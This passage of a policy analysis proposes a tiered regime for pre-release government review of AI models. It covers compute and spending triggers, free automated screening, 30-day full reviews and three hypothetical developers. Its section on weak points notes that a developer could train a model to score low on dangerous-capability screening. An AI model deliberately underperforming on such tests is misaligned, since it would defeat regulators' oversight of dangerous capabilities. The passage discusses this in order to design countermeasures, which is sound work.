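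This exemption depends on the quantity, not the company's size, so a large company can use it for a minor product. The AI equivalent would be a quick review for a release to, say, 1,000 vetted customers. It couldn't apply to open-weight models, because developers can't limit how many people use them. The EPA's treatment of PFAS also suggests that a quick review should exclude models with the most worrying abilities from the start.

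Developers that adapt an existing model could rely on the review of the original, and show only what they had changed and that scores on tests of dangerous capabilities hadn't risen much. This would spare most companies that build on open-weight models a full review, provided that the original had been reviewed. The present voluntary framework leaves out open-weight models, so there would often be no review to rely on.

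Gradual phase-in is the form of relief least suited to pre-release review. A 2012 law gave many newly listed American companies up to five years before an auditor had to confirm their internal controls. Since 2020, a growing French company has had to stay above 50 employees for five years in a row before many of the extra duties apply. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would give developers 90 days to publish a safety framework after they first qualify as large. Such delays are sensible for paperwork and audits, but a dangerous model can do harm from its first day, and even a one-year grace period would cover an entire generation of models.

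### A scheme with separate triggers

The scheme below uses each trigger for the job it does best.

| Part of the scheme | Trigger | What happens | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | More than 10^25 operations, including post-training and teacher models; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data | One-page notice and free automated tests | 5 working days |
| Adapted models | Extra training above 1% of the compute used for a screened original | The developer repeats the automated tests and files the scores | None unless a dangerous score rises by a set amount |
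| Full review | A screening score as high as a reference model that officials consider dangerous | Officials test the model and can block it on published grounds, with prompt review by a court | 30 days |
| Company duties | More than $1 billion a year spent on general-purpose AI, including affiliates | Safety framework, yearly audit and reports on internal use | None |

If officials missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The agency would publish the reference model for each danger but keep the test questions secret, so developers would know roughly where the line was without being able to train for the test. It would review the compute thresholds every six months and could raise or lower them. Open-weight models would go through the same steps, but testers would lightly retrain them before scoring.

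If 150 models a year needed screening and each took three days of a tester's time, two testers could do the work. If all 15 leading models and one in ten of the other 135 went on to full review, the agency would conduct about 29 a year. At the pace assumed earlier for CAISI, screening and full reviews together would require about 52 technical staff, slightly more than NIST's budget request for 2027 would pay for.

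### Three developers under the scheme

Larkfield has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to launch it on March 28. It files its notice on March 1 and gets its scores by March 8. The model matches the reference model at hacking, so officials have until April 7 to test it. Larkfield uses most of that time for its own final checks, so it loses only ten days of sales, worth about $5.6 million. Adding $3 million in fixed costs brings the burden to 4.3% of its revenue, compared with 14% for a 45-day delay. If the model had scored lower, Larkfield would have launched on time. It spends far less than $1 billion a year, so it needs no yearly audit.

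Pellow has 20 employees and $5 million in revenue. It spends $2 million retraining an open-weight model to find flaws in software, adding about 2% to the compute used to train the original. When it repeats the automated tests, the hacking score has risen to the reference level, so Pellow now faces the same 30-day review as Larkfield. Even with free testing, its remaining fixed costs might come to $800,000, or 16% of its revenue. That is a heavy burden on a small company, but Pellow is about to sell a tool that is as capable of attacking networks as a model officials already worry about. The agency could ease that burden by letting Pellow serve vetted security firms during the review.

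Castellan has $30 billion in revenue and spends $12 billion a year on AI. One of its five new models took 9 × 10^25 operations, too few for the state laws to cover it, but here officials screen it like the others. Castellan also has to report on models it uses only internally, because those duties depend on its spending. If fixed costs were $3 million per model, the total for all five would be 0.05% of its revenue. Castellan would probably object most to the reports on internal use, which could reveal its plans to officials months before a launch.

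### Where the scheme breaks down

Companies would still cluster just below the spending line. If the yearly duties cost $10 million, a company that now spends $995 million would hesitate to spend another $10 million unless it expected to earn back $20 million. The damage would be modest, because this would affect only companies within a narrow range of spending, and their models would still face screening.

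The screening test is a more serious weak point, since a developer could train its model to score low and a cheap test can underrate a model even without cheating. Officials could deter some cheating by giving a full review to one in twenty of the models the test cleared. That would require about six more reviews a year and ten more staff, but a developer that cheated would still have a 95% chance of avoiding a full review.

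The biological threshold would cover university laboratories, and most would need only the free test. But a small group could add dangerous biological data to a general-purpose model with far less than 1% extra training, without having to give notice. In such cases, controls on the data or on companies that make DNA to order might prevent more harm than any rule about models.

Any trigger based on developers' own figures can miss developers that never file. Cloud providers could report very large training runs, but many runs near 10^25 operations would look much like ordinary business use. Foreign developers of open-weight models could ignore the scheme, and officials could then screen their models only after release.

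Gains in training efficiency would put the most strain on the tiers. To keep catching models of the same ability, the screening threshold would have to fall about sixfold a year, from 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^23 after two years. The automated tests could probably keep up, since 1,000 models a year would occupy about a dozen testers, but full reviews could not if hundreds of developers reached the reference level at once. The agency would then have to raise that level, which would be safe only if defenders had already dealt with the dangers from models at the old level. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a world like that would justify massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Such work takes years, so it would have to begin while the tiers still worked.
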